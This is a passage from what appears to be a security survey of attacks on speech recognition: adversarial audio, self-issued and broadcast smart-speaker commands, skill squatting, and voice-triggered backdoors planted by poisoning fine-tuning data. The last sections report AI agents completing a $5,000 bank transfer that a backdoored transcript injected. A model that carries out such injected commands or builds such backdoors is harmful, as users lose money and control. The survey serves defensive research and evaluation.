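In the same month as Carlini and Wagner's paper, Yuan, Chen and colleagues presented an attack that did work through a loudspeaker, in *CommanderSong*. They used Kaldi's parameters to alter a song until the recogniser's acoustic model responded to it much as it would to a spoken command. Songs are convenient for carrying commands because many people may play them, and the researchers showed that theirs could spread through YouTube and radio. The first version of *CommanderSong* reports that 94% of the attacks succeeded when the researchers played the songs aloud and gave the recordings to the recogniser.

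Yuan and colleagues' alterations were much stronger than Carlini and Wagner's. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, note that the signal-to-noise ratio in the over-the-air tests was below 2 dB in every case, which means the alteration had more than 63% of the song's power. Yuan and colleagues still considered the changes very hard to notice, and a listener might take them for a poor recording. *Imperio* (2019) adds that the attack is hard to reproduce reliably in other surroundings.

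The room is a large part of the problem. If a loudspeaker plays one sharp click, a microphone picks up the click and then a series of weaker echoes. This pattern, the room's impulse response r, can be used to predict how any other sound will arrive, by adding a delayed and weakened copy for each echo. The attacker can include many such rooms in the optimisation:

minimise the average, over many rooms r, of loss((x + δ) ∗ r, t)

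where ∗ stands for adding the echoes. The resulting alteration is louder, but it no longer depends on one exact arrangement of walls and furniture. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, combined this approach with masking, though they tested it only in simulated rooms. Yakura and Sakuma used real loudspeakers and a radio against DeepSpeech, and some of their recordings worked at least half the time through both. A pop song needed less alteration than an instrumental piece by Bach, probably because parts of the singing already resembled the target words. *Imperio* applied the method to Kaldi and tested one generic attack in a lecture room, a meeting room and an office, including without a direct line between loudspeaker and microphone.

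Attacks that work in simulated rooms can fail in real ones. Those in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) worked most of the time in simulation, but in a real office the best version produced the exact target phrase in 8.4% of trials, and the others never did. The loudspeaker and microphone may be responsible, since each changes the sound in its own way. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) therefore simulates a loudspeaker as well as more than 700 rooms. Its attack works over the air, but people still hear the alteration as noise.

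### Devil's Whisper and commercial assistants

All these attacks needed the recogniser's parameters, which the makers of commercial assistants keep secret. In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) instead optimised songs to fool a combination of two other models. One was a small substitute that they trained to imitate the commercial service, using the service's transcripts of just over 1,500 queries. The other was a larger model whose parameters they knew. An alteration that fools two different models is more likely to exploit something that the commercial recogniser also relies on.

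The researchers found at least one recording that worked for 98% of the commands they tried on Google Assistant, Google Home, Amazon Echo and Microsoft's Cortana. This figure leaves out the recordings that failed, so it is not an attack success rate. It is still relevant to a patient attacker, who can test many versions at home and publish the best one.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack again in 2023. All ten recordings fooled Google's and Microsoft's transcription services when submitted as files, but only two fooled Amazon's. All ten failed when played over the air to Google Home, Amazon Echo, Cortana, Siri and Bixby. The assistants did recognise an ordinary spoken command mixed into the same music at the same power, so the music was not drowning out the command. The researchers suspect that the assistants' processing removed the attack's subtler alteration.

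Fifty failures across five assistants are good evidence that an attacker in 2023 could not reuse the method from 2020 and expect it to work. Ten recordings are a small sample for any one assistant, though, because an attack that worked a quarter of the time would still fail ten times in a row in about 6% of tests.

Another attack in the same tests, SMACK, did better over the air. It changes the rhythm and melody of speech and adds no noise, so there is less for the assistant's processing to remove. It succeeded in four of ten attempts on Google Home and three of ten on Siri. However, the false transcript must sound similar to the real words, such as "an iPhone is coming" for "typhoon is coming".

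### One sound that silences the transcript

An attacker usually cannot know what the user will say, so they cannot prepare an alteration for that exact recording. Carlini and Wagner asked whether a single alteration might work on any speech. In *Muting Whisper* (2024), Raina, Ma and colleagues found one for Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser.

Whisper produces a transcript piece by piece and ends it with a special marker. The researchers optimised a 0.64-second sound over many recordings so that Whisper would predict the end marker straight away, whatever speech followed. With the sound placed before new recordings, the target model returned an empty transcript for more than 97% of them. The optimisation needed the model's parameters, and the researchers added the sound directly to the audio files. This kind of attack could make an assistant ignore a command or hide speech from a filter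 that reads transcripts, but it cannot give the assistant a command. *GhostPrefix* (2026) continues this work with universal prefixes that need no synchronisation.

Disrupting live speech is harder, because the attacker's device has to produce its noise before it knows the next word. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) explains that the noise also interferes with the speech the device hears, leaving it less information for choosing its next sound. Such an attack is untargeted, meaning that any wrong transcript counts as a success. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) formally describes an untargeted attack as maximising the loss for the correct transcript, and a targeted attack as minimising the loss for the transcript the attacker wants.

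### Eight million attacks in simulated rooms

Physical tests are slow, so most studies of over-the-air attacks cover only a few rooms and positions. In *Room for Error*, Cullen, Marchant and colleagues (2026) combined physical tests with a fast simulator and evaluated more than 8 million attacks on Whisper and wav2vec. Accounting for room acoustics raised the word error rate by up to 94.5% in relative terms, enough to take a rate of 20% to about 39%. Earlier studies that ignored the room may therefore have underestimated how much an attacker can spoil a transcript.

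This doesn't support the older claims about hidden commands, because a garbled transcript rarely contains the command an attacker wanted. The 94.5% is also the largest increase, so it can't be used to estimate the effect in a typical room.

Cullen and colleagues also replaced the usual signal-to-noise ratio with two measures, one for how noticeable the attack is at its source and one for its effect at the victim. A single ratio is adequate for a file, or for a song that contains its own alteration, but not when the user's voice and the attacker's noise come from different places. In open space, sound loses about 6 dB each time the distance doubles. If a loudspeaker is four metres from a phone, a person one metre from the loudspeaker hears its noise 12 dB louder than it is at the phone, or with 16 times the power. A ratio measured at the phone would therefore make the attack seem much stealthier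 than it is, and one measured at the loudspeaker would overstate how much noise reaches the phone.

### Altering the input before transcription

Adversarial audio is often fragile, so slightly altering every recording can defend against it. Carlini and colleagues tested this in 2016 by deleting random measurements from the sound. When they kept 92% of the measurements, the share of garbled commands that Google transcribed correctly fell from 42% to 27%, while accuracy on normal speech dropped by only about one percentage point. Keeping 80% reduced the share of garbled commands transcribed correctly to 7%, but lowered accuracy on normal speech by 14 points.

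WaveGuard, which Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues published in 2021, detects attacks with alterations of this kind. It transcribes a recording before and after altering it and counts the characters that differ. Harmless speech should give nearly the same text both times, so a large difference triggers a warning. The system can lower the sampling rate and raise it again, or round the measurements to coarser values (quantisation). It can also rebuild the sound from a compact description. This can be mel features, which follow the ear's sensitivity to pitch, or linear predictive coding (LPC), which models the vocal tract.

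Wang and colleagues tested the four alterations on recordings that had fooled the models they were originally made to attack. They counted an alteration as successful whenever the attacker's transcript no longer appeared, even if the user's words were not recovered. SpecPatch, one of the attacks, uses a short sound to change a command and mute what follows.

| Attack | Resampling | Mel features | Quantisation | LPC |
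|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack built for DeepSpeech | 6/10 | 5/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| Devil's Whisper | 8/10 | 9/10 | 2/10 | 2/10 |
| SpecPatch | 10/10 | 9/10 | 2/10 | 0/10 |
| SMACK | 3/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |

Resampling and mel features stopped most of the attacks that add noise, though they also made the audio noticeably worse. They did little against SMACK, because its changes to rhythm and melody survive the processing as well as ordinary speech does. The results do not include a false positive rate for harmless speech.

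An attacker who knows how a defence alters the audio can include that alteration in the optimisation, as Carlini and Wagner did with MP3 compression. Compression has no useful gradient, so they calculated each step as if compression left the audio unchanged, and the errors averaged out. WaveGuard's designers also ran adaptive attacks, and found mel features and LPC robust even when the attacker knew the whole system. But when Wang and colleagues tested LPC on 40 non-adaptive attack recordings, it stopped only two. Those attacks were often loud enough to survive being played over the air, so a defence that works against faint perturbations may not help against strong ones. Researchers have since tested WaveGuard against AudioHijack, an attack on audio-language models.

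### Looking for inconsistent transcripts

Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, tried to detect attacks by transcribing the first half of a recording alone and comparing the result with the beginning of the full transcript. The two mostly agree in ordinary speech but often differ sharply in adversarial audio, where the alteration was optimised for the recording as a whole. In their tests, the method rated a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless recording about 93% of the time.

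An adaptive attacker can add a second term to the loss so that the first half of the audio also produces the first half of the false transcript. Yang and colleagues made a real attempt to break their check with several attacks of this kind, and reported that it held up. Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found better attacks that defeated it and 12 other published defences.

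A system can also compare the transcripts of several recognisers, on the theory that an alteration built for one will not fool the others. Zeng, Su and colleagues reported detection accuracies above 98% with this method in *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (2019). Detection depends heavily on which recognisers are compared. In Wang and colleagues' tests of Devil's Whisper, comparing Google's transcripts with Amazon's would have exposed at least eight of the ten recordings, but comparing them with Microsoft's would have exposed none, because both Google and Microsoft returned the attacker's command. An adaptive attacker can also optimise against all the recognisers at once if their parameters or good substitutes are available.

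### Training, loudspeaker detection and confirmation

Adversarial training is meant to remove the weakness from the recogniser itself. Developers generate adversarial recordings, label them with the words actually spoken and train the model on them. Wang and colleagues report that, in the study of an attack called OCCAM, this defence lowered the attack's success rate. It also made the recogniser less accurate on clean speech, and training took more than ten times as long.

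Other detectors analyse the sound instead of the transcript. Carlini and colleagues trained a classifier that caught 99.8% of their black-box commands with a false positive rate of 0.2%. It caught only 69% of 51 white-box commands, which were not in its training data and had not been designed to evade it. Void, a later system, is meant to distinguish live speech from loudspeaker playback. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it blocked every Devil's Whisper recording and 80% of the SMACK recordings, but it also rejected 23% of live human speech, which would make an assistant too unreliable for most people.

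Asking the user to confirm a risky command can stop an attack that goes undetected, but only if the confirmation is hard to fake. A fixed spoken "yes" is useless because the attacker can hide it in the recording too. Carlini and colleagues considered audio puzzles that people should solve more easily than computers, but found that Google's recogniser perfectly transcribed more than half of the puzzles from one provider and more than two thirds from another. Confirmation on the phone's screen would be safer, but the user would have to pick up the phone.

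## Smart speakers: broadcast commands, self-issued commands and misheard skill names

Ultrasonic commands and adversarial audio hide the attack from people nearby. Ordinary speech that anyone in the room can hear can also make smart speakers err. The speech may come from a television or from the device's own loudspeaker. It may also come from the user, if an attacker has worked out which words the speech recogniser will get wrong.

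### The Burger King advertisement

In January 2017, a television presenter reported on a six-year-old who had ordered a $162 dollhouse and four pounds of cookies through Alexa. According to PhoneArena's *Burger King ad tries to get your Google Home to list the ingredients*, the presenter's words set off several viewers' Echo speakers, which also began ordering dollhouses and cookies.

Burger King did much the same on purpose that April. A 15-second advertisement ended with a spokesperson saying "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?", and Google Home speakers near the television read aloud from Wikipedia's article on the Whopper. Fortune (2017) reported that Burger King had recently replaced the article with advertising copy. Other people then added ingredients such as "rat and toenail clippings". The speakers recognised the words correctly but answered an advertiser's question with text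 that strangers could edit.

Adland reported that Google blocked the advertisement after about three hours. Android Authority's *Burger King's new TV ad deliberately activates Google Home and Assistant* (2017) noted that Google Home still answered when a person asked the same question, so Google had apparently blocked the recording rather than the words. Burger King then recorded the words again. At least three new versions aired during late-night talk shows, including one in a woman's voice and one in a chipmunk-like voice, and they triggered the speakers again.

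### Acoustic fingerprinting

A manufacturer can program its speakers to ignore a known broadcast by comparing incoming audio with the broadcast's acoustic fingerprint, a compact summary of a recording, such as the pattern of its strongest frequencies over time. The fingerprint changes little when a television plays the sound in a living room, so software can still match it.

In September 2014, Amazon patented two ways for Echo devices to recognise an advertisement and ignore it. In the first, described by Quartz, Amazon sends the devices a snippet of the advertisement before it airs, and each device compares the audio it picks up with the snippet's fingerprint. The second, described in The Ambient's *Why Cardi B didn't fire up your Alexa speaker*, puts an inaudible marker in the advertisement. Both work only if Amazon has the recording in advance.

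When a broadcast that Amazon hasn't fingerprinted in advance wakes many devices at once, an algorithm in Amazon's cloud detects the matching audio, creates a fingerprint on the spot and stops further devices from responding. *Alexa Super Bowl Ad* quotes Amazon's estimate that this keeps as many as 80 to 90% of devices silent. If a broadcast reached a million Echo speakers, at least 100,000 could still respond. The method should also work on a re-recorded advertisement, because it doesn't need the recording beforehand. But it doesn't help against a command played in a single home, where no other device sends matching audio.

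### Alexa versus Alexa

Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022) found in *Alexa versus Alexa* that an Amazon Echo would carry out spoken commands played through its own loudspeaker. An attacker could pair a phone or laptop with the Echo over Bluetooth and play the commands from there. Pairing took about 25 seconds and needed no PIN, and afterwards the attacker could reconnect from outside the house. A remote attacker could instead trick the user into opening a malicious radio station, which could send commands to many Echo devices at once.

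Echo cancellation doesn't always stop a smart speaker from responding to commands it plays itself. To pick up the user's voice over music, the speaker's software estimates how the sound it is playing will reach the microphones and subtracts that estimate. The estimate is never perfect, because the loudspeaker distorts the sound and nearby surfaces reflect it, so enough of a clear command can remain for the recogniser. Esposito and colleagues did not measure how much remained, but they found that commands generally worked best when objects stood close to the Echo, which they attributed to reflections.

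The wake-word logic did not stop the attack either. When an Echo detects its wake word during music, it turns the music down to hear the rest of the request but keeps playing it, so the attacker's recording continued and the Echo could still pick up a short command. The attack failed with audio clips embedded in an app's replies, because the Echo paused them after the wake word and cut off the command. One possible extra check is whether the wake word comes from a single direction, as a person's voice would, or from several. Esposito and colleagues could not confirm whether the Echo Dot already did this.

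Long commands failed at first because the Echo turned its volume down too early. The researchers then found a flaw that made the Echo act as though the Bluetooth audio had ended, so it no longer turned the volume down and longer commands got through. They tested seven commands in ten synthetic voices on a third-generation Echo Dot at half volume, playing each about 12 times in each position. The table gives each command's score for the best voice. A score of 0 means the command never worked, 4 means it worked 31–40% of the time, and 10 means it worked more than 90% of the time.

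| Command | In the open | Near a wall | Objects close by |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Turn off the light" | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| "Call mom" | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| "Call mom", with the volume flaw | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Call a phone number | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Call a phone number, with the volume flaw | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The paper's 99% success rate is for an Echo with objects close by and the volume flaw in use. Even there, "Call mom" scored only 9. The average success rate in other positions was above 50%. More than half of 18 surveyed Echo owners kept theirs among other objects, so the position that favours the attack is common.

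Using the volume flaw, the researchers switched off lights in 14 of 15 attempts, called a chosen number in 11 of 15 and changed a linked calendar in 8 of 9. They bought something in all five attempts, though once it was the wrong item. They also tried replacing the audible commands with songs made by the Devil's Whisper method, but at best 2% of these triggered a complete command.

The attacker could also open a malicious skill (a third-party Alexa app) that posed as Alexa itself. Amazon limited silence in a skill's reply to ten seconds, but the researchers strung pauses together for more than an hour, during which the skill received everything the user said. It passed the requests to the real Alexa and read out the answers after a delay of about five seconds. In three households, it intercepted all 41 commands. Everyone noticed the slow replies and took them for a bug, and one person restarted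 the device.

The attack's main weakness was that people could hear the commands. Everyone in the same room heard them, but nobody more than one room away did. An attacker would therefore do best when the household was asleep or out. The household test was small, and Esposito (2023) notes in *Analysing and Preventing Self-Issued Voice Commands* that the participants already knew the researcher, which may have made them less suspicious.

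The researchers reported the problems to Amazon in January 2021. Amazon rated them as medium severity, but the public record, INCIBE's *CVE-2022-25809* (2022), rates the main flaw as critical, at 9.8 out of 10. Amazon fixed the radio route and the long silences between December 2021 and January 2022. According to Esposito, it had still not properly fixed the Bluetooth route in 2023. Journalists at HotHardware informally tried similar tricks on Google's speakers and could only turn their lights on and off.

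### Measuring which words Alexa gets wrong

Users open a skill by saying its name, as in "Alexa, ask Lyft for a ride", and since 2017 they have not had to enable it first. Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues showed in *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa* (2018) how an attacker could exploit this by giving a malicious skill a name that Alexa tends to confuse with another skill's. Skill squatting resembles registering a misspelt web address, except that the speech recogniser makes the mistake, and the user may have spoken clearly.

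Alexa did not offer transcripts of audio files, so the researchers built a skill that returned whatever text Alexa passed to it. They submitted 11,460 single-word recordings, which covered 188 words and 60 speakers from six dialect regions of the United States. Alexa sometimes gave different transcripts for the same file, so they submitted each file 50 times. Of the 572,319 transcripts they collected, 68.9% were correct.

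An attacker needs errors that are frequent and consistent. Alexa never recognised "unadvised", for example, but transcribed it in 147 different ways, which makes it a poor target. Kumar and colleagues found 24 words that Alexa got wrong more than half the time and for which a single wrong word accounted for more than half of the errors. Eight of these were confused with words that sound identical, as with "sail" and "sale". In ten others, the wrong word differed from the right one by a single phoneme, one of the basic sounds that make up words.

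### From "luck" to "lock"

Alexa often transcribed "luck" as "lock". In the phonetic notation that the researchers used, the two words are

luck = L AH K

lock = L AA K

and differ only in the vowel. The researchers set up one skill called Luck and another called Lock in a developer environment, where no customer could open them by accident. They chose the pair from the errors in half of the speakers' recordings and tested it with the other half, repeating each request five times. When people asked for Luck, Alexa opened Lock 81.9% of the time. Amazon's store already had a skill called Test Your Luck, which an attacker could have imitated with Test Your Lock.

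The researchers tested 27 pairs this way; 25 worked at least once, and 18 worked more than half the time. "Coal" opened Call in every trial. But a consistent transcription error did not guarantee success. Alexa never transcribed "boil" correctly and almost always wrote "Boyle", yet a request for Boil never opened Boyle, and the researchers could not explain why. "Loud" failed because "louder" is Alexa's own command for turning up the volume.

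Kumar and colleagues compiled the sounds that Alexa confused in their recordings and used them to predict errors for 12,869 words they had not tested. For example, if Alexa confuses AH with AA in "luck", it may also turn "duck" into "dock". Alexa made a predicted error at least once for 3,606 of the words, or 28%. This is a generous measure of success, because an error that occurs once in 50 tries is of little use to an attacker.

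Some errors were more common among particular groups. Requests for the skill Fade opened Feed 59% of the time for speakers from the Mid-Atlantic, compared with 14.7% overall. An attacker could use such words to target people by accent, although the researchers had only ten speakers from each region.

### Malicious skills on the real store

Kumar and colleagues found 381 pairs of skills on Amazon's store whose names Alexa was likely to confuse. They had no evidence that anyone had created these skills as attacks. One user of Phish Geek, a skill about the rock band Phish, complained that it gave facts about fish, probably because Alexa had opened Fish Geek instead.

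Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2018), a different team from the one behind DolphinAttack, tested the idea on real customers. Their paper, *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills*, reports that both Alexa and Google Assistant chose the skill with the longest name matching the request. "Alexa, open Capital One please" would normally open the bank's skill, but if someone published a skill called Capital One Please, Alexa could open that one instead. The attack can work even when Alexa recognises every word correctly.

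The team published four skills designed to capture requests for a popular skill called Sleep and Relaxation Sounds. In a month, more than 2,699 people used them and gave 21,308 commands. Some of those commands made sense only for the original skill, so at least some users had opened the wrong one. The number who did so is unknown, since others may have opened the new skills deliberately.

A malicious skill can do more harm once it is open, because the assistant passes it nearly everything the user says, including requests to open another skill. The malicious skill can pretend to comply and keep listening, or imitate a bank's skill and ask for account details. Zhang and colleagues built a detector that looks for suspicious replies from the skill and for requests the user meant for the assistant. Li and colleagues report its accuracy as 95%.

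### Checking skill names

The obvious defence is to compare the sound of a new skill's name with existing names before publishing it. Zhang and colleagues wrote a scanner that does this using phonemes. It flagged 4,718 of the 19,670 skills (24%) on Amazon's market as squatting risks. Amazon could hardly remove them all, since many are presumably harmless, but it could require a closer look at a new name that resembles a bank's. Many skills had identical names. For example, 66 were called "cat facts", and Alexa seemed to choose among them at random. Google did not allow duplicates.

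A skill that passes a name check can still behave differently after approval. *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, a 2021 study of 90,194 skills, found that a developer could publish under any company's name and change the skill's code after Amazon had approved it. Threatpost (2021) reported that Amazon dismissed the security claims. According to Esposito and colleagues, the study found no systematic skill squatting by real attackers.

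*SkillFence* (2022) describes attacks that exploit users' own slips of the tongue, such as asking for "the truth bank skill" when the name is "the true bank skill". A better recogniser would not prevent these attacks. Letting Alexa open only skills that the user had already enabled would protect against both misspoken and misheard names, but users would lose the convenience, introduced by Amazon in 2017, of opening a skill without enabling it first.

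### Recognising who is speaking

Speaker recognition, the voice check that Siri applies to its wake phrase, could stop most broadcast commands, because an actor in an advertisement is unlikely to sound like someone in the household. It is less reliable against a synthetic copy of the owner's voice, and it cannot stop skill squatting, because the user makes the request. At the time of the Alexa versus Alexa study, Alexa could learn its users' voices but did not use them to restrict actions. Esposito and colleagues attribute this to the known ways of fooling such checks.

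Liveness detection, the approach that Void takes, should stop both the television and the Echo's own commands, since both come from a loudspeaker. But some disabled people control their homes through devices that speak for them, and a strict check would lock them out. Esposito therefore suggests letting users choose among four settings:

- accept all synthetic voices
- block only commands from the speaker's own loudspeaker
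- accept only synthetic voices that the device has learned
- block every synthetic voice

Blocking commands from the device's own loudspeaker is a good default, since hardly anyone has a legitimate use for them. Esposito built a neural network for this purpose and reports that it outperformed existing anomaly detectors. A learned synthetic voice from a public service is a weaker safeguard, because an attacker can use the same voice.

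The *VoiceGuard* system (2023) blocked malicious commands with 97% accuracy in tests on an Echo Dot and a Google Home Mini, without changes to either speaker.

### PINs, confirmation and current protections

A PIN can protect purchases or door locks, but the user has to say it aloud, so anyone within earshot can learn it. A malicious skill can also learn it by posing as Alexa and asking for it. A PIN would still have stopped a simple broadcast command, because the makers of the broadcast could not know each viewer's PIN.

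Spoken confirmation is a weaker defence. When Alexa asked for confirmation of a call or purchase, the recording played by Esposito and colleagues answered "yes" after a few seconds. Amazon also emails the buyer, who can then cancel the order, but an email does little to protect someone whose front door has been unlocked.

Muting the microphone blocks all attacks that use sound, but it also disables the assistant's main feature, voice control. In the survey, 89% of Echo owners rarely or never muted theirs.

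Esposito's review of commercial devices found that in 2023 most had secure account logins, encrypted connections and automatic updates, none of which checks who is speaking. Most devices could tell household members apart, but owners could not give each member different permissions, so a device would accept even a payment request from anyone. Some had countermeasures against replayed or self-issued commands, but these did not reliably stop the attacks. The review predates Amazon's Alexa+ and Google's Gemini for Home, so it does not show whether these newer assistants have closed the gaps.

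## A backdoored speech recogniser that responds to one person's voice

In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the speech recogniser and may not need to alter the recording, which is all that adversarial audio changes. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) at Imperial College London built recognisers that transcribed most people normally but produced the attacker's chosen text when one particular person spoke. In one experiment that text was a request to send $5,000, and AI agents that read the transcript made the payment in a simulated bank.

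In the experiment, the recogniser kept the person's words and added a payment order after them. The headline of a Russian news report, Antipov (2026), *Вы сказали «привет», а ИИ услышал «переведи $5000»* ("You said 'hello', and the AI heard 'transfer $5,000'"), suggests instead that the order replaced a greeting.

### How training ties a trigger to a false transcript

The algorithm that trains a recogniser has no way of checking whether the transcripts in the training data are right. Suppose an attacker takes recordings that share some feature, the trigger, and gives them false transcripts. Training then lowers the sum of two losses:

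total loss = loss on ordinary recordings with correct transcripts + loss on trigger recordings with false transcripts

Both can become small as long as the model can tell the two groups of recordings apart. The resulting rule is spread over a huge number of parameters, so an inspector can't simply read it in the model's files.

A voice can be the trigger because recognisers retain information about who is speaking, although they don't need it for the transcript. Krčo and colleagues found that a simple classifier could identify the target speaker from Whisper's internal values about 98% of the time. To strengthen this information, they trained the model to distinguish speakers before linking one speaker to the false output. The extra training barely changed how often the model produced a fixed phrase, but it made transcripts of other people's speech more accurate.

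### Earlier backdoors with sound triggers

In earlier audio backdoors, the trigger was usually a sound that someone had to add. *Can You Hear It?* (Koffas, Conti and colleagues, 2021) used a 21 kHz tone, which people cannot hear. The model had learned to output one particular word when the tone was present, whereas the ultrasound in DolphinAttack carried hidden speech. Poisoning less than 1% of the training recordings gave a success rate close to 100%. When the researchers played the tone to a phone through home cinema speakers, it worked more than 80% of the time at up to one metre, but it was too quiet to override someone talking. The attack also requires a recogniser that samples sound more than 42,000 times a second, and the usual rate for speech is 16,000.

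In *Hidden in Plain Sound*, Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta (2024) planted a backdoor in the smallest version of Whisper. They linked everyday sounds, such as a finger snap, a car horn and a forklift's reversing alarm, to commands for a robotic vehicle, such as "move forward and stop". After they poisoned 5% of the training recordings, the triggers worked about 90% of the time when joined to speech. The word error rate on normal speech changed by less than half a percentage point.

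As a defence, Bartolini and colleagues used voice activity detection, which removes stretches of audio that do not sound like speech. It almost eliminated the finger snap and the noise of a hydraulic lift. A car horn after a spoken sentence was harder to remove and still worked about 60% of the time. The filter also cut some real speech. At a setting that struck a reasonable balance between safety and accuracy, the word error rate rose from 1% to 4%.

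When the trigger is the victim's voice, the attacker does not have to play a sound near the victim, and a filter cannot remove the trigger without also removing the command. But the victim sets off the backdoor whenever they speak, so the attacker cannot choose when it activates, and the victim may soon notice that something is wrong. Krčo and colleagues point out that a backdoor that responds less often might be harder to notice, since a single transfer can be enough.

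### Two minutes of Judi Dench

The attacker needs access to the model during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a trained model to a particular use. The attacker could be a dishonest or compromised supplier, an insider, or someone who tampers with a later training step. Once the model is in use, the attacker needs no access to the victim's device, room or recordings.

The main target was the actor Judi Dench, whose voice appears in a public collection of celebrity recordings. Krčo and colleagues trained a backdoor into Whisper-medium using two minutes of her real speech, and it worked 72.6% of the time. Adding 18 minutes of speech from a voice-cloning program raised this to 90.2%. Using four or six minutes of real speech made almost no further difference. The researchers always tested the backdoor on real recordings from sessions not used in training.

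In the first experiment, the model had to replace everything the target said with "I am hacked". The researchers tried this with Dench and four other actors: Dev Patel, Michael Sheen, Naomi Watts and Ryan Gosling. In the table below, Parakeet is a speech recogniser from Nvidia, and the two Qwen models are audio-language models from Alibaba.

| Model | Success with Dench | Average success with the other four |
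|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 59.8% |
| Whisper-large | 99.5% | 86.8% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 32.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 20.5% |

The 90% and 97% in press reports are therefore results for the voice that worked best. The figure for Whisper-medium is also an average of three training runs with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, so a single run could do much worse. But as with Devil's Whisper, an attacker can make several versions and release the best one.

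The backdoor for Dench's voice rarely responded to anyone else. The false positive rate on other celebrities was 1.7% for Whisper-medium and zero for Parakeet. People who sounded like the target set off such backdoors more often. In Whisper-medium, the backdoor for Naomi Watts responded to 10.9% of recordings from the 16 speakers whose voices were most similar to hers. The Qwen models were less selective. On FLEURS, a standard collection of test recordings, the 3B model printed "I am hacked" for 26% of the recordings and the 7B model for 19%, which any tester would notice.

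Krčo and colleagues also altered the Dench recordings to imitate worse conditions. The success rate on Whisper-medium fell to 81% with background noise and 84% with echoes. Limiting the sound to the frequencies of a telephone line reduced it to 53%, with very large differences between training runs.

A subtler backdoor left most of the transcript intact but added or removed a "not", for example turning "didn't" into "did". It made the intended change in 35% of the suitable recordings, compared with 12.6% without the extra stage of training on speaker identity. The lower success rate may not make this backdoor much less of a threat, because a missing "not" is much harder to spot than "I am hacked".

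### Why ordinary accuracy tests miss it

The word error rate is an average over the test recordings. If the target is not among the speakers, the backdoor is not triggered and hardly affects the rate. Even if one in 1,000 test words came from the target and the model got all of them wrong, the rate would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points. Backdoors triggered by a sound also have little effect on average accuracy. *SpeechGuard* (2026) describes a small spoken-command model that was 92.3% accurate with a backdoor and 92.7% without one, although the trigger worked every time.

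The voice-triggered backdoor made some models noticeably less accurate. Whisper-medium's word error rate rose only from 3.5% to 4.2% on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings the researchers also used in training. On FLEURS, which was new to the tampered model, it almost doubled, from 6.7% to 13.2%. A buyer who compared the model with the original would have seen that it had become worse, but not why, since legitimate fine-tuning can have the same effect. The backdoor was harder to notice in Parakeet, whose error rate rose by at most 1.6 percentage points on any of the three test collections.

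A better test would be to have the likely victim speak to the model before anyone relies on it. If a backdoor responds to each of that person's recordings independently with a 50% chance, the chance that five recordings all fail to trigger it is about 3%. But the tester has to guess who the target is, and would need many more recordings to detect a backdoor designed to respond rarely.

### What happened when agents read the transcript

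For the payment experiment, Krčo and colleagues trained Whisper-medium to add the $5,000 request to whatever Dench said. It did so in 93.2% of 190 recordings of Dench and in 1.7% of recordings of other people. The researchers then gave altered transcripts to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o and three of Anthropic's Claude models. The agents could use the tools of a simulated bank, and the transcript was their main instruction from the user.

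| Agent | Made the transfer after reading an altered transcript |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 70.8% |
| Claude Opus | 82.3% |

These percentages exclude recordings in which Whisper failed to add the request. Multiplying the success rates of the two stages gives a rough estimate of 45% to 77% for the whole attack, depending on the agent. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B added the request less often (77.4%). With its transcripts, GPT-4o made the transfer 94.8% of the time. The paper's abstract gives 96.9% for adding the request and up to 87.5% for carrying it out, but these figures do not match the paper's detailed results.

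The agents had little reason for suspicion because, as Zorz (2026) notes in *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000*, the request seemed to come straight from the user. Marking fetched material as data, a defence against indirect prompt injection, would probably not help, because the attacker's sentence is part of the user's message. Checking the speaker's identity would not help either, because the right person is speaking.

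### Fine-tuning on clean data

Krčo and colleagues tested two defences, each against both the Patel and Watts backdoors. The first was to fine-tune the tampered model again on recordings with correct transcripts. They tried three sets of recordings: VoxPopuli (a collection of political speeches), celebrity recordings that included the target's voice, and celebrity recordings that did not.

| Model and target | Before | After VoxPopuli | After celebrities without the target | After celebrities with the target |
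|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Whisper-medium, Watts | 66.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0% |

Almost any further training removed the backdoor from Whisper, even without recordings of the target. Only training that included the target's voice removed it completely from Qwen, and a defender who does not know the target may not have those recordings. Two voices are too few to explain why Watts's backdoor persisted so much better than Patel's. The researchers did not test a backdoor built to survive later fine-tuning.

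Work on sound triggers gives further reason for caution. Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, reused a backdoored audio encoder in a new speech model and trained the other components on clean data. A backdoor that changed transcripts stopped working, but one that made the model label speakers as angry still worked 63.5% of the time. Nafez, Kiani Feriz and colleagues (2026), in *GhostWord*, used short noises to change single words, such as "denied" to "allowed", and tested four more elaborate ways to remove the backdoor. On average, these cut its success rate from 89.3% to 29.1% but raised the word error rate on clean speech from 21.5% to 45%, which would make most recognisers useless.

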